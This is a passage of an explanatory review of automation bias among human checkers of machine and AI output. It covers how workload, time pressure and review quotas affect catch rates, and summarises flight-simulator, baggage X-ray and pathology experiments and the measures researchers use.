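# Automation bias under workload, time pressure and review quotas

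## Automation bias and the pressures that act on a human checker

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Researchers first studied it in aviation, and later in bail decisions, healthcare and the military, according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, a paper on automated decisions in government. In most of these settings, a machine makes a first pass and a person checks the result before anyone acts on it.

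A radiographer might have to check 400 wrist X-rays on which a program has drawn a red box around every suspected fracture. One image shows a thin crack but has no box. If she passes the image because it has no box, she makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In another image, the program has boxed a harmless shadow, and a second view of the same wrist shows that the bone is whole. If she confirms the fracture anyway, she makes a commission error, which means following the machine's wrong advice although better evidence was available. Rejecting the box would be an override, a decision that departs from the machine's output.

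Complacency means monitoring a machine less often than its known failure rate warrants. It is a pattern of behavior, so it can't be identified from a single image. Suppose a hospital has told a checker that its program misses one fracture in twenty, and she has stopped opening the images in which the program marked no fracture. She is complacent even on a day when the program makes no errors. An error by the program that gets past her is called an escaped error. Her catch rate is the share of the program's errors that she finds and corrects.

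### Three pressures and a time budget

Someone who calls this radiographer overloaded could mean several things. Workload is the total demand on a checker's attention, which comes from the number of items, their difficulty, and whatever else she has to do at the same time, such as answering the phone or watching a second screen. Time pressure is having less time for an item than she would choose to take, and she can feel it even in a silent room with one task and a countdown clock. A review quota is the number of items her employer expects her to complete in a set period. A quota often shortens the time per item, but it also rewards finished items, which could lower her catch rate even when she has time to spare. Accepting a box takes one click, while overriding it might take a typed reason and a call to a doctor but counts the same towards the target.

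These pressures are best considered separately because the evidence on them is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which people relied more on automation under time limits and another in which they relied on it less when time was critical. It also notes that automation bias, which most research links to multitasking, can occur when people have only one task. The difficulty of verifying the machine's output may be enough to cause it.

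The time budget is a simple division:

seconds per item = working seconds ÷ number of items

A checker with six hours to review 400 images has 54 seconds for each, and a quota of 600 would leave 36. Whether that is tight depends on the work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, paid raters used web research to check whether single sentences written by an AI model were factually accurate. They averaged 25.2 sentences an hour, or about 143 seconds each. In a later round, which used sentences on which an AI fact-checker had been less confident, raters averaged 14.2 an hour, or about 254 seconds each, though most groups in that round also had the fact-checker's notes to read. At those speeds, a rater would check roughly 151 or 85 sentences in six hours, so a quota of 400 would require a different kind of check.

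A workload cap limits how many items a checker may complete in a set period, which guarantees a minimum average time available per item. A cap of 100 images in six hours leaves an average of at least 216 seconds per image, although it doesn't require the radiographer to use that time.

An average also doesn't show how a checker divides her time. If she has 400 images and an average of 54 seconds for each, she could spend 30 seconds on each of 360 easy ones and still have four and a half minutes for each of the other 40. This works well if she knows which 40 need the extra time. Often the quickest way to choose them is to use the machine's own flags, but then the errors it failed to flag get only 30 seconds.

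### Divided attention or sensible economy

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the empirical studies and gave attention a central role in explaining both complacency and automation bias. Researchers had usually treated the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that they are overlapping results of the same processes. On their reading of the evidence, much of it from flight simulators, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People then focus on the manual tasks and check the automation less often because it seems to be working well. Automation bias also depends partly on attention, and when the aid is imperfect, it produces both omission and commission errors.

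They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. In their model, personal, situational and machine-related factors all interact, which makes the model hard to refute as a whole. Its most testable claim is that complacency should shrink when competing tasks are removed.

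A rival view is that checking a reliable machine less often can be the right thing to do. Suppose the radiographer needs a minute to check an image without a box properly, and she spots four in five of the fractures that the program missed. If 3% of those images contain a fracture, she finds one about every 42 minutes. If the program improves and only 0.3% do, each one takes her about seven hours to find. A hospital might well want her to spend those hours on something else. Jain and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, likewise describe over-reliance as often a rational trade-off.

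On this view, calling people complacent assumes that they looked too seldom, which no one can judge without a standard for how often is enough. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety investigations, quotes the human-factors researchers Moray and Inagaki, who wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies such a standard for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, by assigning a penalty to the way participants divide their attention. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which counts against the idea that a reliable machine needs less monitoring, at least in that task. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable did monitor it in a way that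 incurred a higher penalty, but they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the view that people with a reliable machine grow complacent.

A similar dispute concerns how to grade a single decision. *In Search of Verifiability*, a 2023 paper on AI advice, describes two hypothetical loan applications with identical details and the same AI recommendation, which turns out right for one and wrong for the other. If we grade by outcome, a loan officer who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, despite having no way to tell the cases apart. The paper instead proposes grading the strategy, so following the AI is appropriate when one should expect it to do better than the person, even if it later proves wrong.

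The economic argument seems strongest for complacency and for omission errors, where checking takes time and usually finds nothing. It is weaker for commission errors. When the second view of the wrist is already on the screen and shows an unbroken bone, the radiographer saves very little by ignoring it. A careful check takes her minutes and may make her miss a target, but the patient is the one harmed if she misses an error, so a choice that is rational for her can be bad for the hospital. This might explain why instructions have so little effect, since telling people to be careful does not change how much time they have.

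The two accounts make different predictions. If divided attention causes automation bias, competing tasks should increase it even without a deadline or target. If people are saving effort, changing what they are paid for should change how much they check, even when they have a single task and no distractions.

### How researchers measure the bias

To show that a machine's wrong advice caused a person's mistake, a researcher has to know what that person would have done without it. One method is to compare accuracy on the same items with wrong advice and with no advice. Without that baseline, it would be easy to blame the AI for mistakes people would have made anyway, because items that machines get wrong tend to be hard for people too. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, on the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, raters working without it were right 71.3% of the time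 on sentences the AI got right and 61.5% of the time on those it got wrong.

Raters who saw the AI's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than the baseline on sentences the AI got wrong, and reached 86% accuracy on those it got right. These effects offset each other enough that overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Other raters saw only the search results and quoted evidence. Their accuracy rose to 79.3% where the AI was right, and was 64.0% where it was wrong, which was not significantly different from working alone. Reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden most of these differences, so *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends evaluating responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

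Another method compares the same person's accuracy before and after the advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points after incorrect feedback.

A stricter version counts "negative consultations", cases in which a person changes a correct first judgment to match wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate beside each patch. The negative consultation rate was about 7%, and they report rates of 6% to 11% from earlier studies in other medical fields. The measure isolates commission errors well but does not count omission errors. A few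 of the changes might also be ordinary inconsistency, since the two judgments were two weeks apart.

The method works only when the person's first judgment differs from the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts decisions by whether the person's initial answer was right, whether the AI was right, and whether the person switched. It does not count cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start as reliance, because nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI or already thought the same.

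For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (machine's estimate − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, from zero (no change) to one (complete adoption). If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the machine's figure is 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI in which the average weight was about 0.54. These figures don't establish whether people should have moved that far, since moving halfway towards good, independent advice is generally sensible.

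### Why agreement rates mislead

Workplace logs seldom contain a checker's first judgment or a verified answer, but they do show how often the checker agreed with the machine. If a machine is right on 97% of 1,000 yes-or-no items and a checker agrees with it on 97%, the machine has made 30 errors and the checker has overridden it 30 times. We can't tell from those two numbers whether the overrides were on the 30 items the machine got wrong.

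| Checker | Agreement | Machine errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Catch rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 97% | 30 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Asleep, overriding at random | 97% | about 1 | about 29 | about 3% | about 94% |
| Wrong at every override | 97% | 0 | 30 | 0% | 94% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 97% |

A checker who overrides every wrong output and no others has the same agreement rate as an inattentive one who overrides the same number at random. When most outputs are right, most random overrides fall on right outputs, so the inattentive checker does worse than someone who accepts everything. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem. If an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their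 final accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

Final accuracy is also a poor guide when the machine is good. In the table, it changes by only six points while the catch rate goes from zero to 100%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) observes that people can score well with an accurate system just by complying with it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that when a team's accuracy rises, people may have become better at telling good advice from bad, or may just be following correct advice more often.

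In their own experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that drew on photographs and specifications. Some participants could see what the AI had concluded from each source. When the two conclusions visibly agreed, people followed the AI more, although it was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. They did not get any better at spotting its mistakes.

To measure the catch rate, an employer therefore has to know which outputs were wrong. The employer can have a second expert re-examine a sample, or add known mistakes, called seeded errors, to the queue and count how many the checker finds.

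### Automation bias with current AI

Older research provides fairly strong evidence that automation bias exists, though much of it comes from systems far simpler than today's. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* quotes Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review of 74 papers, which described the bias as "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields". Rosbach and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis in which erroneous clinical decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%.

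Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model showed the bias in their diagnostic reasoning. Language models might cause more automation bias than older software did, because their fluent, assured prose can convey more confidence than the content deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls that concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

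Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with 2,784 people on an AI-assisted annotation task, which is probably the most relevant result they report for a checker short of time. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI.

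## Flight simulators: monitoring a machine while doing other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether complacency shrinks without competing tasks. The experiment used 40 people and a flight simulation on a desktop computer, and ran for four 30-minute sessions. In the full version, participants tracked a target by hand, managed the fuel and monitored an automated system at the same time. The automation detected most malfunctions, and participants had to catch the ones it missed.

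The researchers varied the share of malfunctions that the routine detected. In the NASA study *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Prinzel (2002) gives the two levels as 87.5% and 56.25%, so the routine missed either two or seven of every 16 malfunctions. The level stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

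After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation kept changing in reliability. Prinzel adds that people with constantly poor automation did as badly as those with constantly good automation. This counts against the view that people who check less are sensibly saving effort, because automation that misses seven of 16 malfunctions gives them plenty of reason to check.

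When system monitoring was the only task, participants detected the failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was or whether its reliability varied. This condition tests the effect of workload because it removes the tracking and fuel tasks but leaves the automated task unchanged. If people had missed failures simply because they trusted the machine, they should have kept missing them here. But workload can't be the whole explanation either, because participants whose automation varied in reliability had the same three tasks as everyone else in the full version and caught many more failures. Poor monitoring seems to have required both other work and a machine that behaved the same way for long enough.

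The result fits the attention account well, but it doesn't refute the economic account, since a person with nothing else to do gives up nothing by watching the machine.

### Replications and a null result

An earlier experiment had found much less sign of complacency. Prinzel reports that in 1989 Thackray and Touchstone asked people to do a simulated air traffic control task, with or without an automated aid that gave advice on avoiding collisions. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session. Participants were slower to respond to the first failure but faster to respond to the second. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency had not developed because the session was short and people had only one task. The first reason looks weak, since their own effect appeared after about 20 minutes. Their single-task condition supports the second reason.

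Prinzel also describes a 1997 replication by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman. Half of the participants used automation that was constantly 87.5% reliable, and the other half used automation whose reliability alternated. Monitoring was again poor only with constant reliability. The researchers also moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, but this didn't help, so people were probably not missing failures just because the display was at the edge of their vision.

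Singh, Tiwari and Singh ran a larger version with 120 non-pilots and three levels of reliability. Contrary to the 1993 result, the level of reliability mattered, with more complacency when it was constantly high. Participants also rated how hard they felt they were working, and among those with the highly reliable automation, this rating fell between the first session and the last. The group most prone to miss failures therefore did not feel increasingly overloaded. The effect has replicated across the three experiments, but Indramani Singh is an author of all of them, so they do not include an independent replication.

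### What students miss when an aid is watching

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment that used an unaided group as its baseline. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their plane passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into its red zone. If they didn't react, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student looking elsewhere could miss the event. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

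Across 100 events, the aid did not flag six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, although a correct instrument on the same screen contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

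Workload alone can't explain the omission errors. Both groups had the same tasks and rated the experiment as equally difficult, yet the unaided students, who had to watch everything themselves, noticed 97% of the six events. That figure is slightly generous because the researchers counted any response as noticing, even a press of the wrong button. Excessive trust in the aid doesn't explain the errors well either. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it guessed about 81%, so they relied on it to monitor even though they underestimated its accuracy. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds.

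The aided students still did better overall. The table below shows the average number of correct responses, with the two middle rows calculated from the error counts and the totals.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 on which it was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

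The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on events it got wrong. It was wrong on 12 events in 100, so it improved accuracy overall. If students kept behaving the same way and the aid's errors remained an even mix of silences and wrong instructions, that net benefit would disappear once the aid was wrong on about 20 events in 100.

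### Whether professional pilots do better

Students who take part for course credit may not behave like professional pilots. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported on professional pilots who flew a simulated "glass cockpit", one with computer displays in place of most dials, and who could make both kinds of error. Aviation Today, a trade publication, describes trials with pilots on a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, in which the crew-alert system falsely indicated an engine fire. Although the researchers had reminded the pilots during flight preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine.

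On a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They did not follow this rule during the flight, so by their own standard, their response was not a justified precaution against a real fire.

Aviation Today also mentions a separate study comparing cockpit equipment, in which 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) summarise an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on in-flight icing in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Aids that correctly identified the type of icing helped pilots considerably, but when the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel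 from the plane's movement that something didn't fit. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do.

So expertise did not remove the problem. It is harder to say whether expertise reduces it, because these studies gave pilots and students different tasks, and the students' 65% error rate on gauges isn't comparable with the pilots' near-100% rate on one fire alarm. Mosier has also reported that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. That would make sense if the automation had been right for most of their years of flying.

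Skitka tested whether having a second crew member, as airliners do, reduces errors. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. The second student in each pair shared responsibility for monitoring but also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Pairs made as many omission and commission errors as students flying alone. Both members of each pair were busy, so the study doesn't show how much a second checker with no other task would help.

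The same experiment compared training methods. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't significantly reduce commission errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen. Explaining what omission and commission errors are, and how people come to make them, reduced commission errors: students who heard this explanation followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, against 3.84 after ordinary training. Their omission errors did not fall. A reminder to compare an instruction with a gauge applies when the instruction appears, but nothing on the screen shows a student that the aid has missed something.

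### Answering for accuracy or for speed

If people rely on automation to save effort, incentives should affect how much they check it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again with students on a simulated flight. They made different groups accountable for overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, the speed of their responses, or the tracking task. A comparison group was not accountable for anything in particular.

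Participants held accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors, but those held accountable for response time or tracking did not.

No laboratory experiment comes closer to showing what a speed target rewards. Everyone had the same tasks on the same screen, so the groups differed only in what they expected to explain afterwards. A review quota also makes people answerable for speed, and it can leave accuracy out entirely if the employer counts only finished items. On this evidence, such a quota would lose the benefit of holding people accountable. The experiment doesn't show that speed targets cause errors, which would require the speed group to do worse than people with no target. People who answered for overall performance, which presumably includes speed, still made fewer errors, so demanding speed may do little harm if accuracy counts too.

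*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a 2017 experiment in which 52 students did a visual search task set in simulated combat, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, but not when they were held accountable.

When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some of their professional pilots, however, it made no significant difference to performance. Looking back through the data, they found that pilots who said they *felt* accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This could mean that a sense of responsibility makes people careful, or equally that careful people describe themselves as responsible. Pilots already know that their passengers' lives depend on them, so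 an experimenter's request to justify their choices may have added little. Image labelers paid by the piece might respond more like the students, but none of these experiments included any.

### What people learn from a failure

A run of correct outputs could make a checker gradually more careless. Manzey and colleagues compared the effect of such a run with that of seeing the machine fail, in 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, and the student could inspect the underlying readings before confirming the repair. Students also had two side tasks, one of which was to record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds.

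Half of the students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start, and half did not. The aid was then right either five or 20 times in a row before it made a wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 students who had never seen it fail, nine accepted the wrong diagnosis (20.4%). Of the 44 who had seen one failure, two did (4.5%).

The length of the successful run made no significant difference. Among students with no earlier failure, six of 22 made the error after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after 20. If carelessness built up slowly, the error should have been more common after the longer run, but with such small numbers the difference may be chance.

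The early failure also led students to check more. They looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, against 92.0% for students who had not experienced one. Their trust in the aid, measured by questionnaire, recovered slowly over the following diagnoses, but they kept checking at the higher rate. So asking people how much they trust a machine may be a poor way to find out whether they are checking it.

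If one failure makes people more cautious, the dozens in the 1993 experiment should have done so too, but participants whose automation had constant reliability kept missing its failures. The likeliest explanation is that people learn only from failures they find out about. In the life-support simulation, a wrong repair left the warning light red, so students soon knew they had made an error. In Skitka's flights, a gauge that a student overlooked returned to normal without any alert. At work, people probably don't find out about most of the errors they let through. Seeded errors could make checkers more cautious, but only if the employer tells them which ones they missed.

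Manzey and colleagues also examined which readings the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened every one, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked these five what they had seen, four could not report it correctly. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had also opened all the necessary information first.

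This makes activity logs weak evidence of human review, because a log would show that these students did a complete check. A checker under a quota might learn the same routine, opening each document because the procedure requires it and taking in very little, but the experiments didn't test that.

### From the cockpit to a review queue

Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks, though the studies of pilots make this less worrying. The sessions also lasted only hours, while habits at work form over months or years. This could matter more, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how it affected the size of the effects they found.

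Another limit of these experiments is that their machines fail far more often than real ones. Skitka's aid was wrong on 12 events in 100, and the 1993 routine missed at least one malfunction in eight. Researchers need failures to measure how often people miss them, but a commercial aircraft's warning system might work for years. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines plane crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 people. According to Prinzel, the crew had not used the taxi checklist, which would have shown them that the flaps and slats were not extended, and the take-off warning system that should have alerted them was not working. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to complacent reliance on automation. A single crash can't establish that, but this one fits the pattern of an omission error after a very rare machine failure. Since students did worst when they had never seen the aid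 fail, laboratory experiments may well understate how often people miss rare failures.

The tasks also differ. In a simulator, an event can pass while the participant is looking at something else, but an image in a review queue stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, so she is at least looking at it. The omission rates from these experiments therefore probably don't apply to her, and someone with a single queue and a quiet room resembles the 1993 participants who had only one task and monitored well. The student who opens every reading without taking it in is a closer match.

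These researchers increased workload by adding tasks, whereas a higher review quota leaves less time for each item. Dividing attention between three displays and hurrying through one are different demands, so findings about the first can't be applied to the second without separate evidence.

One comparison in this literature bears on hurry. On essentially the same life-support task, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) used an aid that repaired the fault by itself unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed interval. Participants with this aid spent more time cross-checking than participants whose aid only gave advice. In Manzey and colleagues' version, the most automated aid acted as soon as the operator confirmed. Participants with that aid accepted its diagnoses faster than participants with less automated aids did, and they skipped more of the checks on the most complex faults. Manzey and colleagues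 point out that participants in Lorenz and colleagues' study could not speed up the repair by confirming quickly, because the interval was fixed.

If that is the reason, people used the time for checking only when they couldn't save it by finishing early. A workload cap is a little like the fixed interval, because a checker who has reached the cap gains nothing by having finished early, while a quota rewards quick confirmation. The evidence for this reading is thin, because the two experiments differed in other ways, and Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the earlier result hard to interpret. An experiment that separated hurry from divided attention would have to keep the task the same and change only the time available for each item.

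## Experiments with a clock: baggage X-rays and pathology images

The most direct way to test time pressure is to change only the time allowed per item. Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, did this with images of blood cells, though without any AI. They asked 37 undergraduates and 19 pathologists whether each cell was a "blast" cell, a sign of acute leukaemia. In some blocks of 100 images, participants had five seconds per image and were told to be accurate. In others, they had one second, were told to be quick, and saw the message "Too Slow!" if they answered late.

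The researchers scored how well people could tell the two kinds of cell apart, on a scale where zero means guessing. With less time, the students' score fell from 1.45 to 1.22, the less experienced pathologists' from 2.22 to 1.86, and the experienced pathologists' from 2.73 to 2.50. Only the students' drop was statistically significant, but each group of pathologists had at most ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

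### The speed-accuracy trade-off

Psychologists call this pattern the speed-accuracy trade-off: people who settle for less evidence answer sooner but make more mistakes. Trueblood and colleagues described it with the diffusion decision model, which treats a decision as a running tally. Each moment of looking adds evidence for one answer or the other, with some random error, and the person answers when the tally reaches a threshold. More cautious people set a higher threshold. The one-second limit mainly lowered the threshold, in pathologists as well as in students. Trueblood and colleagues also cite research in which Pap smear screeners became less accurate when they sped up.

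In separate blocks, a red dot appeared before half of the images to signal that the next cell was probably a blast. The researchers told participants that the dot was right only 65% of the time, and thought the pathologists might ignore it. Both groups still leaned slightly towards "blast" before the image appeared, which in the model means that the tally starts closer to that answer.

The experiment never combined the dot with the one-second limit, but the model predicts what would happen. Suppose advice moves a person's starting belief in one answer from 50% to 62%. An unhurried person answers once she is 95% sure, and a hurried one once she is 82% sure. The model then gives these error rates (the inputs are illustrative and do not come from the experiment):

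| | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 5.0% | 3.0% | 8.3% |
| Hurried | 18.0% | 9.1% | 32.6% |

In this model, time pressure magnifies the effect of advice, good or bad, even though hurried and unhurried people trust it equally. The hurried person has collected less evidence of her own, so the advice has more influence on her decision. Wrong advice raises the unhurried person's error rate by about three percentage points and the hurried person's by about 15. Right advice also helps the hurried person more. Advice that is right 85% of the time lowers the unhurried error rate by about one point and the hurried rate by between five and six. If it is right only half the time, it raises them by about 0.6 and three points.

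### Baggage X-rays and drone targets

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found much the same pattern in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*. Their participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task using an automated aid. People short of time depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) follows up a related experiment by Rice and Keller. In that experiment, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while people under time pressure tended to follow it and equalled or exceeded its performance. In the follow-up, time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find, presumably because people can then do well without the aid.

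Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, did not find the extra dependence. They gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to decide whether an X-rayed bag contained a gun or a knife. Participants saw each whole image for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it piece by piece with a small movable window, which let the researchers measure how much of the image each participant searched. In half of the 240 trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time put a red or green frame around the image.

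Accuracy was 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five. Most of the extra mistakes were missed weapons. Participants with five seconds moved the window about 30% faster but still uncovered less of the bags that had no weapon. The shorter time limit reduced accuracy about as much with the aid as without it, and no measure gave evidence that hurried participants depended on the aid more.

Rieger and colleagues suggest several reasons for the disagreement. The earlier studies used much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. The 2021 aid was also only moderately reliable, and the task was not very hard. Participants were right 88.3% of the time without the aid and 86.3% with it, so depending on it less was fairly sensible. This explanation fits the unhurried group better. Participants given five seconds averaged slightly less than the aid's 85%, so following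 it every time would not have lowered their average accuracy.

The design also limits what the null result can establish about automation bias. In every block of 60 bags, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so a green frame was right 22 times in 23 and a red one 29 times in 37. Each participant was shown only two weapons that the aid missed, both near the end of a block, so there is almost no data on omission errors. Participants also knew that running out of time counted as answering "no weapon", so some of the extra misses under the five-second limit may have been unfinished searches.

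In 2022 Rieger and Manzey reported two more baggage experiments, in which people had either 4.5 or nine seconds per X-ray. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, time pressure lowered accuracy whether or not people had an aid. When the advice came after people had looked for themselves, time pressure lowered accuracy only for those without an aid. Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as a case of people relying less on automation when time is critical. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, so there is no sign that time pressure stopped them from under-using good advice.

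*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) adds evidence that the order matters. People under time pressure over-relied on the AI more, and answered more quickly, when its answer came first. People without time pressure did not show this difference. That fits the diffusion model, in which early advice gives one answer a head start. But a head start can't be the full explanation, because the 2021 aid also gave its advice first.

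### Rare targets and unexpected places

Half of the bags in the 2021 experiment contained a weapon, whereas a real screener might go for weeks without seeing one. This matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). Someone who almost never finds anything tends to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting a find.

The five-second limit had similar effects. Participants gave up sooner on bags without a weapon and became more reluctant to say that a weapon was present. If the effects of rarity and time pressure add together, an experiment that puts weapons in half the bags will underestimate how many a hurried screener misses. The 2021 experiment did not vary how common weapons were, so it can't test whether the effects add.

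The experiment did vary where the weapons appeared, with 70% of them in the same quarter of the image in each half of the experiment. Participants given ten seconds were equally accurate wherever the weapon was. Those given five seconds were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when it was outside that quarter. They seem to have searched the most likely quarter first and sometimes run out of time before searching the rest.

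For a person checking an AI, the rare target is the AI's mistake. If an AI that is wrong on 15 items in 100 is improved until it is wrong on only one in 200, the prevalence effect suggests that the person will catch a smaller share of its mistakes, even if each one is as easy to see as before. Fewer errors may still get through in total, because the improved AI makes far fewer.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

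Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour cell percentages in 20 image patches, first alone and then with AI. They also tested time pressure by putting a ten-second countdown on ten of the patches in each round. The AI, a working cell detector, was highly accurate on about half of the patches and often well off on the others.

| Average error, in percentage points | No time limit | Ten seconds |
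|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| With AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |

The time limit added 1.74 points to the error without AI and 0.49 with it. Pathologists did slightly better with both AI and a time limit than with neither. The AI appears to have reduced the harm from time pressure, but the evidence is weak because the two increases did not differ significantly (p = 0.46). The increase without AI was itself significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction.

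Negative consultations, in which a pathologist gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, occurred in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) both with and without the time limit. With so few cases, there could still be a moderate difference in either direction.

The rate also depends on which estimates count as right. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. If the true figure is 23%, an expert who follows the AI from 24% to 26% has made an error by this measure. If the true figure is 50%, an expert who follows it from 50% to 80% has not. Counted this way, the AI's advice turned 38 right estimates wrong and only 29 wrong ones right, although it reduced the average error.

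The negative consultations did look worse under time pressure. In those cases, estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues report this difference only descriptively. Both sets of errors varied widely, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five.

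### How much weight the AI's estimate got

The clearest effect of the countdown was on the weight of advice, the measure of how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the machine's. The ordinary version can fall below zero or rise above one, so Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always stays between the two:

reliance = size of the change ÷ (size of the change + remaining distance from the AI's estimate)

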